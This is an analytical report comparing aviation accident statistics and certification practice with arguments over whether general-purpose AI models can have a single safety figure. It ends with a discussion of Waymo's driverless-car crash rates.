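Commuters had 33 accidents in each period, so their accident rate rose fivefold only because they made fewer flights. The small aircraft's own risk may still have risen somewhat. If these aircraft had made as many flights in 1994 to 1996 as they did later, at the same risk, they would have had all 33 of the earlier accidents. But the one fatal commuter accident of 1996, at Quincy, Illinois, involved a 19-seat Beech 1900. For their risk to have doubled, the small aircraft must have had only about half of the earlier accidents.

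The combined accident rate rose by 45%, which is too much to be chance. Reclassification can't explain the rise either, because the combined total includes the same flights before and after. Either the airlines' existing flights had more accidents, or the newly added ones did, or investigators recorded more minor events. Fatal accidents fell by a third, but the numbers are so small that this could be chance.

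None of these figures isolates the effect of the stricter rules. The aircraft that came under those rules had 10 to 30 seats, and the published tables count them first in the commuter total and then in the airline total. Measuring the effect would require accident and departure counts by number of seats for several years before and after March 1997.

### Comparisons that hold some factors fixed

Airlines that follow the same rules can still differ in safety. After a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, AIN's *Torqued* (2009) called the official claim of "one level of safety" a myth and argued that regional and major airlines met the same minimum rules but weren't equally safe. Congress later raised the hours that airline co-pilots need, although both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500. The column gives an opinion and doesn't compare rates, but in 2009 nonscheduled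 flights under Part 121 had about ten times the accident rate of scheduled ones. The rules for these two groups differ slightly, because nonscheduled airlines don't need certificated dispatchers. Nonscheduled airlines also carry more cargo and fly to less familiar airports.

#### Alaska

Terrain and weather can raise the risk even among flights under the same rules, as in Alaska. Many Part 135 operators there serve remote places without the communications and weather reporting needed for instrument flight, so pilots often fly by sight, beneath cloud and between mountains. The NTSB describes six accidents in which the pilot had sole authority over the flight or shared it with ordinary support staff. Five were in Alaska, and all five involved visual flights in poor visibility.

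In one of the five, near Angoon in April 2016, the pilot radioed his partner that he was diverting over lower ground. He had probably mistaken one valley for another, and he hit a mountain. His partner, the company's only other employee, was flying at the time and couldn't check the route on the tracking system. A dispatcher might have noticed the error, or the pilot might have noticed it himself with better weather information. The NTSB wants both dispatchers and better weather information, and in 2018 it asked the FAA to install communications and weather equipment across Alaska.

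No separate accident rate for Alaskan Part 135 flying is readily available, so the size of the effect is unknown. The share of five in six accidents is not a reliable estimate of it, because the NTSB chose these cases to illustrate poor control of flights and did not sample them at random.

#### Air ambulances

Helicopter ambulances face stricter rules than most on-demand operators, but their job is harder because calls come at any hour and in any weather, and crews may have to land at unfamiliar, unprepared sites. They had 16 accidents in 2021 and 2022 combined, over about 1.38 million flight hours in the FAA's survey, or 1.2 per 100,000 hours. On-demand flying as a whole had about 1.0 per 100,000 hours in 2014, the last year that is easy to compare.

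The stricter rules may have offset much of the extra danger. They may also have made little difference, or the job may be less dangerous than it sounds. Operators began reporting their own hours only after the 2014 rule, so there is no good baseline from before it.

#### Business jets

Business jets flown under Part 91 are the closest thing to a test of how safe good pilots and good aircraft are under light rules. Companies usually hire professional crews for them, and the FAA believes that most of these operators follow corporate aviation's best practices even when the rules don't require it. In its review of US turbine aircraft from 1990 to 2001, the FAA found that fractional ownership flights, which were then under Part 91's general rules, were very safe.

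Cirium's worldwide figure for 2024, about 0.04 fatal accidents per 100 business jets, gives a rough rate. If each jet flew 300 hours in the year, which is an assumption, the calculation is

0.04 ÷ (100 × 300) × 100,000 ≈ 0.13 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours

The rate would be 0.20 at 200 hours each and 0.08 at 500 hours. All of these rates are far below the 0.65 for US general aviation in 2023, and probably below the rate for on-demand flying. They are also more than ten times the airlines' long-run rate of 0.006. Professional crews and capable aircraft therefore seem to account for a large part of the gap between private flying and the airlines, even without airline rules. But the estimate is based on only eight accidents and includes chartered and foreign jets.

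#### Audited airlines

Airlines on the IATA Operational Safety Audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and other airlines had 2.55. These rates imply about 30 accidents among the audited airlines and 21 among the rest. The rate for unaudited airlines is 2.6 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 4.5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

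Selection is a more serious rival. Airlines that can pass an audit, and are willing to pay for one, may already have newer jets, stronger regulators and better airports. IATA also publishes rates for its members (0.72) and non-members (3.09), and these figures make a closer comparison possible. It says that every member capable of taking the audit is on the registry. If that covers practically all members, the remaining audited flights belong to non-members:

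| Airlines in 2025 | Flights (millions) | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA members | 29.0 | 21 | 0.72 |
| Audited non-members | about 1.5 | about 9 | about 6 |
| Unaudited airlines | 8.2 | 21 | 2.55 |

On this calculation, audited non-members had more than twice the accident rate of unaudited airlines. The audited group's whole advantage in 2025 came from IATA members, which suggests that the headline comparison mostly reflects what kind of airline joins IATA. Nine accidents in one year is a small number, and airlines in difficult regions may seek an audit because their partners insist on it, so these figures don't show that audits are useless or harmful. A better test would follow airlines before and after their first audit, alongside similar airlines not yet audited.

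### One level of safety or a safety continuum

If much of the gap comes from terrain, aircraft and mission, regulators have to decide how much of it to accept. The NTSB has long held that the travelling public deserves one level of safety in all commercial aviation, but it doesn't conclude that every operator needs identical rules. In its 2024 review, it recognises that air ambulances and Alaskan operators face risks that airlines don't, and calls for targeted measures that would let these operators keep providing their services.

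The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025) follows what the agency calls the safety continuum, in which certification becomes more demanding as the public's exposure to risk grows. A person who flies alone in a home-built aircraft has chosen the risk and controls much of it, while an airline passenger has almost no control over it. Federal law makes a similar distinction. According to the FAA, the law requires it to consider airlines' duty to provide "the highest possible degree of safety in the public interest". For flying that isn't for hire, the agency's own policy gives weight to people's right to accept personal risk.

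The 2025 rule applied the continuum to light-sport aircraft, a class of simple recreational aircraft. It removed their weight limit and allowed more seats, higher speeds and new kinds of engine. With extra training, sport pilots may now fly helicopters or fly at night. The FAA relied partly on the good safety record of light-sport aircraft since 2004, but that record comes from lighter and slower aircraft, so it is weaker evidence about the ones the new rule admits.

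#### Certification targets

The continuum also appears in the reliability the FAA expects of aircraft systems. The FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes, *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), sets a limit for each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people.

| Class | Typical aeroplane | Limit for each catastrophic failure condition, per flight hour |
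|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 1 million |
| II | Two or more piston engines, or turbine power, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 10 million |
| III | The same engine types and single piston engines, above 6,000 pounds | 1 in 100 million |
| IV | Commuter aeroplanes | 1 in 1 billion |

The standards differ most for catastrophic failures, which the smallest aeroplanes are allowed to have a thousand times as often as commuter aeroplanes. The limit for minor failures is 1 in 1,000 hours in every class.

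The FAA derived the limit for Class I from past accidents. In poor visibility, small single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident in 10,000 hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About 10% of those accidents came from failures of the aeroplane's systems, and the FAA assumed that a typical aeroplane had ten possible catastrophic failures:

1/10,000 × 10% ÷ 10 = 1/1,000,000

The starting figure applies only to flying in poor visibility. It is 10 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, about 15 times the 2023 general aviation rate.

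One objection is that the method turns old differences in safety into standards for new aircraft, because a class with a poor record gets a lenient limit. The FAA replies that pilots of small aeroplanes have a better chance of surviving a failure because these aircraft stall at low speeds, handle gently and seldom fly in extreme weather.

The FAA also argues that a uniform standard can make flying more dangerous. According to its *Safety Continuum for Part 27 Normal Category Rotorcraft Systems and Equipment*, a draft policy for small helicopters, private flying, instruction and crop spraying account for more than half of these helicopters' accidents but a much smaller share of their hours. Owners who fly for these purposes may be unable to afford equipment that meets the strictest standard, and so fly without it.

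An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose a device prevents 2 fatal accidents per million hours in the helicopters that carry it. Under a strict standard its own failures cause 0.1 per million hours, but only 10% of owners can afford it. Under a looser standard its failures cause 1 per million hours, and 50% of owners buy it. The accidents avoided per million hours across the whole fleet are

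Strict: 10% × (2 − 0.1) = 0.19

Looser: 50% × (2 − 1) = 0.50

The looser standard saves more lives, although each device is less reliable. If only 15% of owners bought the device at the lower price, the saving would fall to 0.15 and the strict standard would be better. The case for the continuum here depends on how buyers respond to price, which the draft policy asserts but doesn't measure.

No manufacturer could show by flying that a system meets the strictest limit, a failure rate below 1 in 1 billion hours. By the 3/N rule, that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 160 years of US airline flying at the current rate. Manufacturers therefore rely on engineering analysis of how systems fail, supported by tests. The FAA also requires that no single failure of an aeroplane function can be catastrophic.

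### The dispute over scheduled charters

Public charters, the airline-like flights that may operate under Part 135, are the hardest current case for both positions. They are governed by Part 380 of the Department of Transportation's rules, and their pilots are exempt from the 1,500-hour rule and from mandatory retirement at 65, according to Travel Weekly's *FAA will craft regulations for public air charters*. The best-known operator, JSX, flies from private terminals, where passengers can arrive less than half an hour before departure.

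The FAA first asked for comments on ending the exception in August 2023 and received about 60,000. The Spokesman-Review reported that the agency warned the rapid growth of these flights would pose "an increased risk to safety if left unchecked". The main pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, argues in FLYING's *FAA Moves to Restrict Public Charter Flights* that some airlines use the exception to cut costs by avoiding lifesaving rules. American Airlines and Southwest also want the exception ended.

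AIN's *Aviation Orgs Question FAA over Proposed Public Charter Overhaul* (2023) reports that six aviation groups answered that the FAA had no data to support the change. One of them, the US business aviation association NBAA (2024), warns that small communities could lose air service and suspects that large airlines are using safety and security as a pretext to suppress competition. JSX has accused American and Southwest of this. Both airlines deny it and say they want one standard for all regularly scheduled flights.

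The critics are right that the accident data don't settle the question. Published statistics count public charters as part of on-demand flying, so there is no separate accident rate for them. To show from a clean record alone that its fatal accident rate was as low as the airlines' rate of one per 16.3 million hours, an operator would need to fly about 49 million hours without a fatal accident. At 100,000 hours a year, that would take nearly 500 years.

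The outcome therefore depends largely on whether operators must show that they are as safe as airlines or the FAA must show that they are more dangerous. Operators can't prove equal safety from accident records, and the FAA may have to wait for several crashes before it can prove greater danger.

The safety continuum does little to justify the exception. A passenger on a 30-seat jet has no more control over the flight when a charter company sells the ticket than when an airline does, and the same number of people are exposed to the risk. The better argument is that if airline rules made a small-town route too expensive, some passengers would drive instead, and driving has its own risks. In 2024 the FAA said it would convene a panel to study a possible compromise, a new Part 135 authority for scheduled flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats. This authority would partly reverse the 1997 change.

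Since then, government decisions have favoured the operators. In September 2025 the government listed the change of definitions as a "long-term" action, according to *DOT and FAA Consider Part 380 Definitional Rulemaking* (2025), a note from the US law firm Eckert Seamans. The Department of Transportation also authorised a charter subsidiary of the regional airline SkyWest over the pilots' union's objections, and declined to rule on whether such flights amount to scheduled service.

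In February 2026, Representative Timothy Kennedy introduced a bill that would put scheduled public charters with more than nine seats under Part 121. It would take effect 90 days after becoming law, even if the FAA had not yet written the detailed rules. congress.wiki's *Safe Flights for Passengers and Flight Crews Act* (2026) lists no progress after the bill's introduction. Meanwhile, JSX is still expanding, with new routes from Bedford, Massachusetts, to Teterboro and Miami, according to ch-aviation's *US's JSX to launch Boston routes to New York and Miami*.

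## Arguments over a single safety figure for general-purpose AI

Some critics of single safety figures for general-purpose AI argue by analogy with aviation. Regulators approve particular aircraft designs and particular kinds of flying, so these critics see no reason to accept one figure for a model with many unrelated uses. Defenders of single figures reply that developers need to compare versions of a model, and that governments need to know how much harm it does in total.

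### Khlaaf's argument from type certification

Khlaaf (2023) compares AI models with aircraft designs in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper published by the security company Trail of Bits and released again as a preprint in June 2026. Under Part 21 of the US rules, the FAA certifies each aircraft design, or type, against stated airworthiness requirements. There is no standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle, and Khlaaf argues that insisting on first evaluating a general AI model for every conceivable task would be just as contrary to safety practice.

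Her remedy is the operational design domain, which she takes from automated driving. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather, for example, may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. General models have no stated domain and so many applications, each with its own risks, that Khlaaf calls the evaluation of their safety intractable. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, with the operating conditions described under five headings:

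| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | People who use, train or check the system, or whom it affects | End users, data labellers, human reviewers |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | Training data, source code, the user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that might suffer more of the harm | Race, age, disability |
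| Assets | What an organisation could lose | Data, computing power, money |

An assessor chooses an application, works through the combinations of categories and lists the hazards each one suggests. Each hazard gets a risk index based on its severity and probability. The developer then reduces the worst risks, and the assessor recalculates the index.

One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training images underrepresent some groups of patients. Its entry combines health, end users, training data and race, and the potential harm is a missed cancer in a patient who isn't white. An overall accuracy figure could hide this problem if most test images showed white skin.

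Khlaaf also doubts that methods built on random failure rates suit AI, because software failures are systematic, meaning that a design fault causes them and remains until someone changes the design. Hardware failures are largely random, so engineers can measure how often a part fails. She treats the probability of AI failures as an open problem, which is also a difficulty for her own method because its risk index requires a probability. In one of her examples, the band labelled "occasional" covers a hundredfold range, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

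Type certification supports only part of her argument. A type certificate approves a design and sets limits such as maximum weight and speed, but an airline, a charter company and a private owner can all fly the same type under different operating rules. Regulators therefore assess the design once for all users and also set rules for each kind of use. A general-purpose AI model could likewise undergo some tests itself and a further assessment for each application.

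The lack of a stated operational design domain isn't evidence that a model is high-risk. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a metal rod in a car. The commenter thinks the car is equally safe whether or not anyone has written a safety standard for the rod, but that it would be foolish to use the rod without one. Similarly, people can't tell how safe a model is without a stated domain, but the model may still be safe in many of its uses.

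### Safety as a property of the whole system

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) reaches the stronger conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, was responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts. He follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and their procedures. On this view, a model can be reliable by itself, but whether it is safe depends on the system it is part of.

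His first example is a facial recognition system that can identify people very accurately but does serious harm because its owner uses it to persecute them. His second is the weather models used in aviation. They often make wrong predictions, but pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes, so they can usually prevent a wrong forecast from causing an accident.

Aviation statistics also distinguish failures from accidents, since an engine failure alone usually isn't an accident. An AI model's failure rate is closer to an engine failure rate than to an accident rate, even if the tester calculates it separately for each use. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often users notice the errors and what happens when they don't.

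Dobbe also thinks generality itself adds risk. Physical materials limit what an engineer can build, but software has few such limits, so developers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands what the program should or shouldn't do. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility, and Dobbe considers generative AI its most extreme case.

His detailed advice is milder than the word "oxymoron" suggests. He says general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe "in some ways" and recommends simpler models for many safety-critical jobs. Component figures can still be useful even if his argument is right. Aircraft manufacturers use the failure rates of parts to show that a whole system meets the FAA's limits, and a model's failure rate could be used the same way in a larger assessment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from researchers at the University of York, proposes such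 a whole-system assessment for both narrow and general-purpose AI.

Context matters even more for deliberate misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a phishing email can look like any other email. The malicious part is the web page or attachment behind it, which the model has no access to. A model could refuse every request for a phishing email only by refusing to write emails, so its failure rate at "preventing phishing" has no clear meaning without information from outside the model.

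### Operating conditions for machine learning in aviation

Aviation already applies much of Khlaaf's approach to narrow machine learning. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) asks developers to define operating conditions for the whole system, then in more detail for the part that contains the learned model. The more detailed conditions determine which training data the developer collects and what the system monitors in flight. EASA (2026) also suggests that regulators ask applicants what the system should not be used for.

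The 2024 guidance covers machine learning but leaves large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for later. In aircraft, EASA would also not initially accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA (2026) has since proposed an edition that covers more techniques, as well as systems that work without a human present.

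Even for narrow systems, it is difficult to define the operating domain completely. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) explain that some ranges, such as altitude, can be easy to state, but the relations between conditions are much harder. For example, a suitable landing speed depends on weather and visibility. They propose deriving the domain from recorded data instead of relying only on experts, and note that any such domain remains an approximation.

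Developers must then show that their tests cover the whole domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes and checking the data in each. If a developer splits each condition into ten ranges, three conditions make 1,000 boxes and ten conditions make 10 billion. A chatbot has no obvious list of conditions to split, because a request in ordinary language can concern almost anything.

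Developers can still limit their claims to a stated use by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for that use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a template that limits the claim to authorised employees who use text from internal sources. Another template requires the system to stop, reduce its functions or hand over to a person when it leaves the tested conditions.

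*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) would define a robot's domain by permission as well as ability. A robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but if hospital policy forbids this at certain hours, the corridor is outside its domain at those times and the safety guarantees lapse. An airline's operations specifications similarly limit where it may fly, even if its aircraft could go further.

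A written limit helps only if the system keeps to it. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave language models a specific purpose and tested whether they refused requests outside it. None did so reliably, although added instructions helped considerably. Newer models may do better, but a developer who publishes a safety figure for a customer service assistant also needs to show that it refuses requests outside that role, such as those for medical advice.

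### The case for a general figure

The best use of a general figure is to compare two versions of a model on the same tasks. The weights in the pooled-rate formula then stay fixed, so any change in the figure comes from the model:

R(new) − R(old) = Σ wᵢ × (rᵢ(new) − rᵢ(old))

The strata here are tasks, each weighted by its share of the test. A consumer price index similarly prices a fixed basket of goods. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, uses prepared sets of prompts and a reference system, and states the application context and kinds of hazard it covers. A buyer can use it to compare two products without claiming to know how often either will cause harm in real use.

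OpenAI has also tried to make the weights realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with de-identified conversations from an earlier model. They replace the old model's last response with one from the new model and count how often the new model behaves badly. After release, OpenAI can check the forecast by repeating the count on real conversations.

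*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* examines types of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. It reports that simulating deployment predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. A general figure can therefore be informative about a new model's behaviour, provided that the sample resembles actual use.

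The method takes its mix of uses from the previous model, but people may bring different tasks to a more capable one. Agents are the hardest to test this way because their behaviour depends on files, networks and other programs that the tester has to reproduce. Outside researchers lack access to private conversations. OpenAI has examined whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users agreed to their release in exchange for free access, but those users may not be typical.

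Some hazards also depend more on the model than on how it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text from their argument, because such output is a problem whatever the user does with it. Cullen O'Keefe argues in his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

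The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why people need safety figures for a design as well as for its uses. The crashes involved airlines on different continents, so accident rates by airline or region would have counted them separately, while a count for the aircraft type included both. Similarly, a fault in an AI model could appear once in a law firm, once in a hospital and once in a bank, and look like a rare accident in each.

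Finally, governments have good reason to care about total harm. A yearly total of aviation deaths shows the size of the problem, though not any individual passenger's risk. The equivalent for AI is the number of tasks multiplied by the pooled failure rate, adjusted for severity. If a developer halves a model's failure rate while its use triples, each task is safer but the number of failures rises by 50%. Governments couldn't calculate that total from separate failure rates for each type of task unless someone also published the number of tasks of each type.

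### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates uses of AI separately from general-purpose models. Many of the duties for AI systems depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. A system for screening job applicants is generally high-risk, so its provider must manage its risks and declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider of a system that sorts holiday photographs has far fewer duties.

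The Act attaches duties to general-purpose models themselves. Providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. As passed, the Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training compute is a rough measure of capability and does not depend on whether people use the model for poetry or for hiring.

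Both sets of duties can apply to one product. A company that uses a general chatbot to screen applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties of that role. This resembles a charter company starting a scheduled jet service with an aircraft it already owns. The Act does not set a maximum failure rate in either part.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Dobbe considers product standards of this general kind too narrow to ensure safety, because they concentrate on technical measures. He also warns that a single standard for certifying general-purpose systems would benefit large technology companies by sparing them the work of assessing each context.

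### One model with three uses

A general-purpose model's overall failure rate can depend heavily on what people use it for. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 letters, once in 10,000 health questions and once in 100 software changes it makes as an agent. Customers who mostly write letters would see a lower overall failure rate than customers who use the agent much more.

| Use | Failure rate | Share of tasks, office customers | Share of tasks, technical customers |
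|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.001% | 90% | 50% |
| Health questions | 0.01% | 9.9% | 30% |
| Software changes | 1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| **All uses** | | **0.0029%, or 1 in 34,600** | **0.20%, or 1 in 490** |

The sums for the last row are

Office: (0.9 × 0.00001) + (0.099 × 0.0001) + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.0000289

Technical: (0.5 × 0.00001) + (0.3 × 0.0001) + (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.002035

The second figure is 70 times the first, although both groups use the same model. Neither figure is much use to someone who wants to know about software changes. Even among the office customers, these changes make up one task in a thousand but cause about a third of the failures.

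The use mix can also determine which version of a model looks safer. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate on health questions, to 1 in 5,000, and cuts the rate on software changes from 1% to 0.9%. The overall failure rate falls by 8% for the technical customers but rises by 31% for the office customers, even though each calculation holds the use mix fixed, as a good benchmark should.

If every use improves, the overall safety figure improves whatever the weights, so a single number is enough to show the direction. When some uses improve and others get worse, the direction can depend on the weights. A developer who publishes a fixed-task comparison should therefore publish the weights too, along with any large changes in individual uses.

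### The cost of separate figures

Reporting a separate safety figure for each use takes far more testing than reporting a single figure. By the 3/N rule, a developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. To show the same for each of several uses, the developer needs that many trials for each use.

| What the claim covers | Strata | Failure-free trials |
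|---|---|---|
| One fixed mixture of tasks | 1 | 30,000 |
| The three uses in the example | 3 | 90,000 |
| The 17 application domains on Khlaaf's list | 17 | 510,000 |
| Those domains for each of her eight kinds of user or agent | 136 | 4,080,000 |

Khlaaf uses these combinations to look for hazards and doesn't ask for a measured rate in each one. But anyone who wanted statistical proof at that level of detail would have to generate a large number of outputs and judge every one. At five minutes each, a person would need 2,500 hours to judge 30,000 outputs. An automatic grader would be quicker, but if it wrongly reported a failure once in 1,000 outputs, it would report about 30 failures in a run of 30,000 that had none.

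The test is also harder to pass than the target suggests. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000 tasks is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. Developers can allow for a few failures if they run more trials, about 47,000 if they allow one.

Testing many domains separately also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. A domain whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If all 17 domains had that rate, the chance of at least one passing would be 58%. To keep that chance at 5%, the developer would need about 58,000 trials without a failure in each domain, or nearly a million in all.

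A pooled test is much cheaper, but it gives little evidence about rare uses. If the developer in the example ran 30,000 tasks in the office customers' proportions, only 30 of them would be software changes. The model fails at one software change in 100, so it would complete all 30 without a failure about 74% of the time. It would complete the whole test without a failure about 42% of the time. After such a result, the developer could truthfully report an overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but a customer who bought the system to change software would face a hundred times that risk.

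Finding a serious weakness in one use takes far fewer trials than showing that a use is safe. If 1 in 100 software changes fails, 300 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A developer could run a few hundred trials in every domain to look for serious weaknesses, and save the large tests for uses in which a failure could kill someone or cost a great deal. Uses where failures do less harm could have looser limits. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 letters go wrong takes 3,000 trials without a failure, rather than the 30,000 needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

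### Where the comparison with aviation fails

The law usually fixes a flight's category before departure, but a chatbot user can ask for help with a letter and then ask about a drug dose in the next message. The conversation then falls into two categories, and nobody declares the change in advance. In this respect, a task within a conversation is more like a phase of flight than a type of operation, because someone has to classify it afterwards.

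Sorting errors can greatly distort the measured failure rate for a rare use. Among the office customers in the example, if a program wrongly labeled 1% of the letters as software changes, letters would make up 90% of the supposed software changes. The measured failure rate for software changes would then fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Aviation also has disputes over how to classify some flights, but regulators don't mistake thousands of private flights for airline services.

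AI also has no agreed unit of harm. Aviation has legal definitions of an accident, although published counts still differ. An AI failure might be an invented legal citation, a leaked medical record or a biased hiring decision. Khlaaf's severity scale includes injury, death, manipulation, discrimination and financial loss, so assessors have to decide how these compare. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that safety may involve several criteria that can't be reduced to one scale.

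The unit of exposure is just as unsettled. Testers could count messages, conversations, completed tasks or the steps an agent takes. An agent can look much more reliable per step than per task. One that fails once in 20,000 steps will fail about 1 task in 100 if each task takes 200 steps and any failure ruins the task. Airlines and regulators have a similar choice between flight hours and departures, but they agree on what those units mean.

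The NTSB can leave deliberate acts out of its accident rates because they are rare, but misuse is one of the main concerns with general-purpose AI. A rate based on ordinary users' requests doesn't predict how often a determined attacker will succeed, because the attacker looks for the requests on which the model is weakest and can try again.

The same failure can also occur across many uses and copies of a model. The workshop report compares one bad driver with a fleet of automated vehicles that all make the same unsafe decision. Most aircraft accidents are separate events, so a long record with few accidents is good evidence of safety. But if thousands of customers run one AI model, the same fault can affect them all on the same day. The 737 MAX is aviation's nearest equivalent, but even there the fault was triggered only on aircraft with a faulty sensor reading.

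The 3/N rule assumes independent trials, so it gives too low an upper bound when trials share faults. Suppose a tester writes 300 basic prompts and makes 100 variations of each. If all the variations of a prompt succeed or fail together, the 30,000 trials contain only as much information as 300. If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 1%, rather than the 0.01% the tester would report.

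Sharing one model across uses can also reduce the testing needed for separate safety figures. If letters and health questions fail for the same reason, tests of one provide evidence about the other, and the developer may not need 30,000 trials in each. A correction to the model can also reach every user at once, which an airline cannot do with a fleet of aircraft. But the developer has to show that the uses share faults, and each new version of the model may change which faults they share.

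## What AI tests and operating records show about differences between uses

Driverless cars are a useful first comparison with aviation because their operators state where the cars may drive, and regulators can change those limits. General-purpose AI systems have no such limits, and most of the evidence about them comes from tests rather than real use.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Waymo's rate includes every such crash, whoever was at fault.

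| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human crash rate varies more from city to city than Waymo's does. The highest human rate, in San Francisco, is 3.4 times the lowest, in Phoenix, while Waymo's highest rate is only 1.7 times its lowest. San Francisco strongly influences Waymo's overall reduction because it accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same miles. In Phoenix and Los Angeles together, the reduction is about 68%. If Waymo expanded mainly into cities like those two, its overall reduction would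 shrink even if its cars drove as well as before.

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, based on about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo had no such crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so it lists a 100% reduction in each, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. By the 3/N rule, the upper bound on the true rate in Los Angeles is 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta the upper bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

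The reduction also depends heavily on the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
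| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the crashes expected of human drivers in this table but 53% of Waymo's. In some of Waymo's crashes, another driver presumably ran into the Waymo car, which better driving by Waymo can only partly prevent.

Nearly two-thirds of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were at intersections or involved pedestrians or cyclists. Excluding those three types, the reduction in injury crashes is 68%. Freeways have few intersections, pedestrians or cyclists, so much of Waymo's advantage on city streets comes from avoiding crashes that are rare on freeways. The 68% can't be used to predict the reduction on freeways either, because speeds and traffic differ.

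### How the human benchmark works

A fair comparison requires human drivers who use similar roads. Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then weights each area of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. Without this weighting, a taxi service that works mostly in dense, crash-prone districts would look less safe than it is.

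Waymo counts each of its vehicles that is in a crash, so the human figure must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police reported about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's vehicle count with the human crash count would make Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

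Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that US regulators estimate go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The correction is a national estimate and may not fit each city, but the main result doesn't depend on it. The rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed is also 82% lower, and Waymo applies no correction to that comparison.

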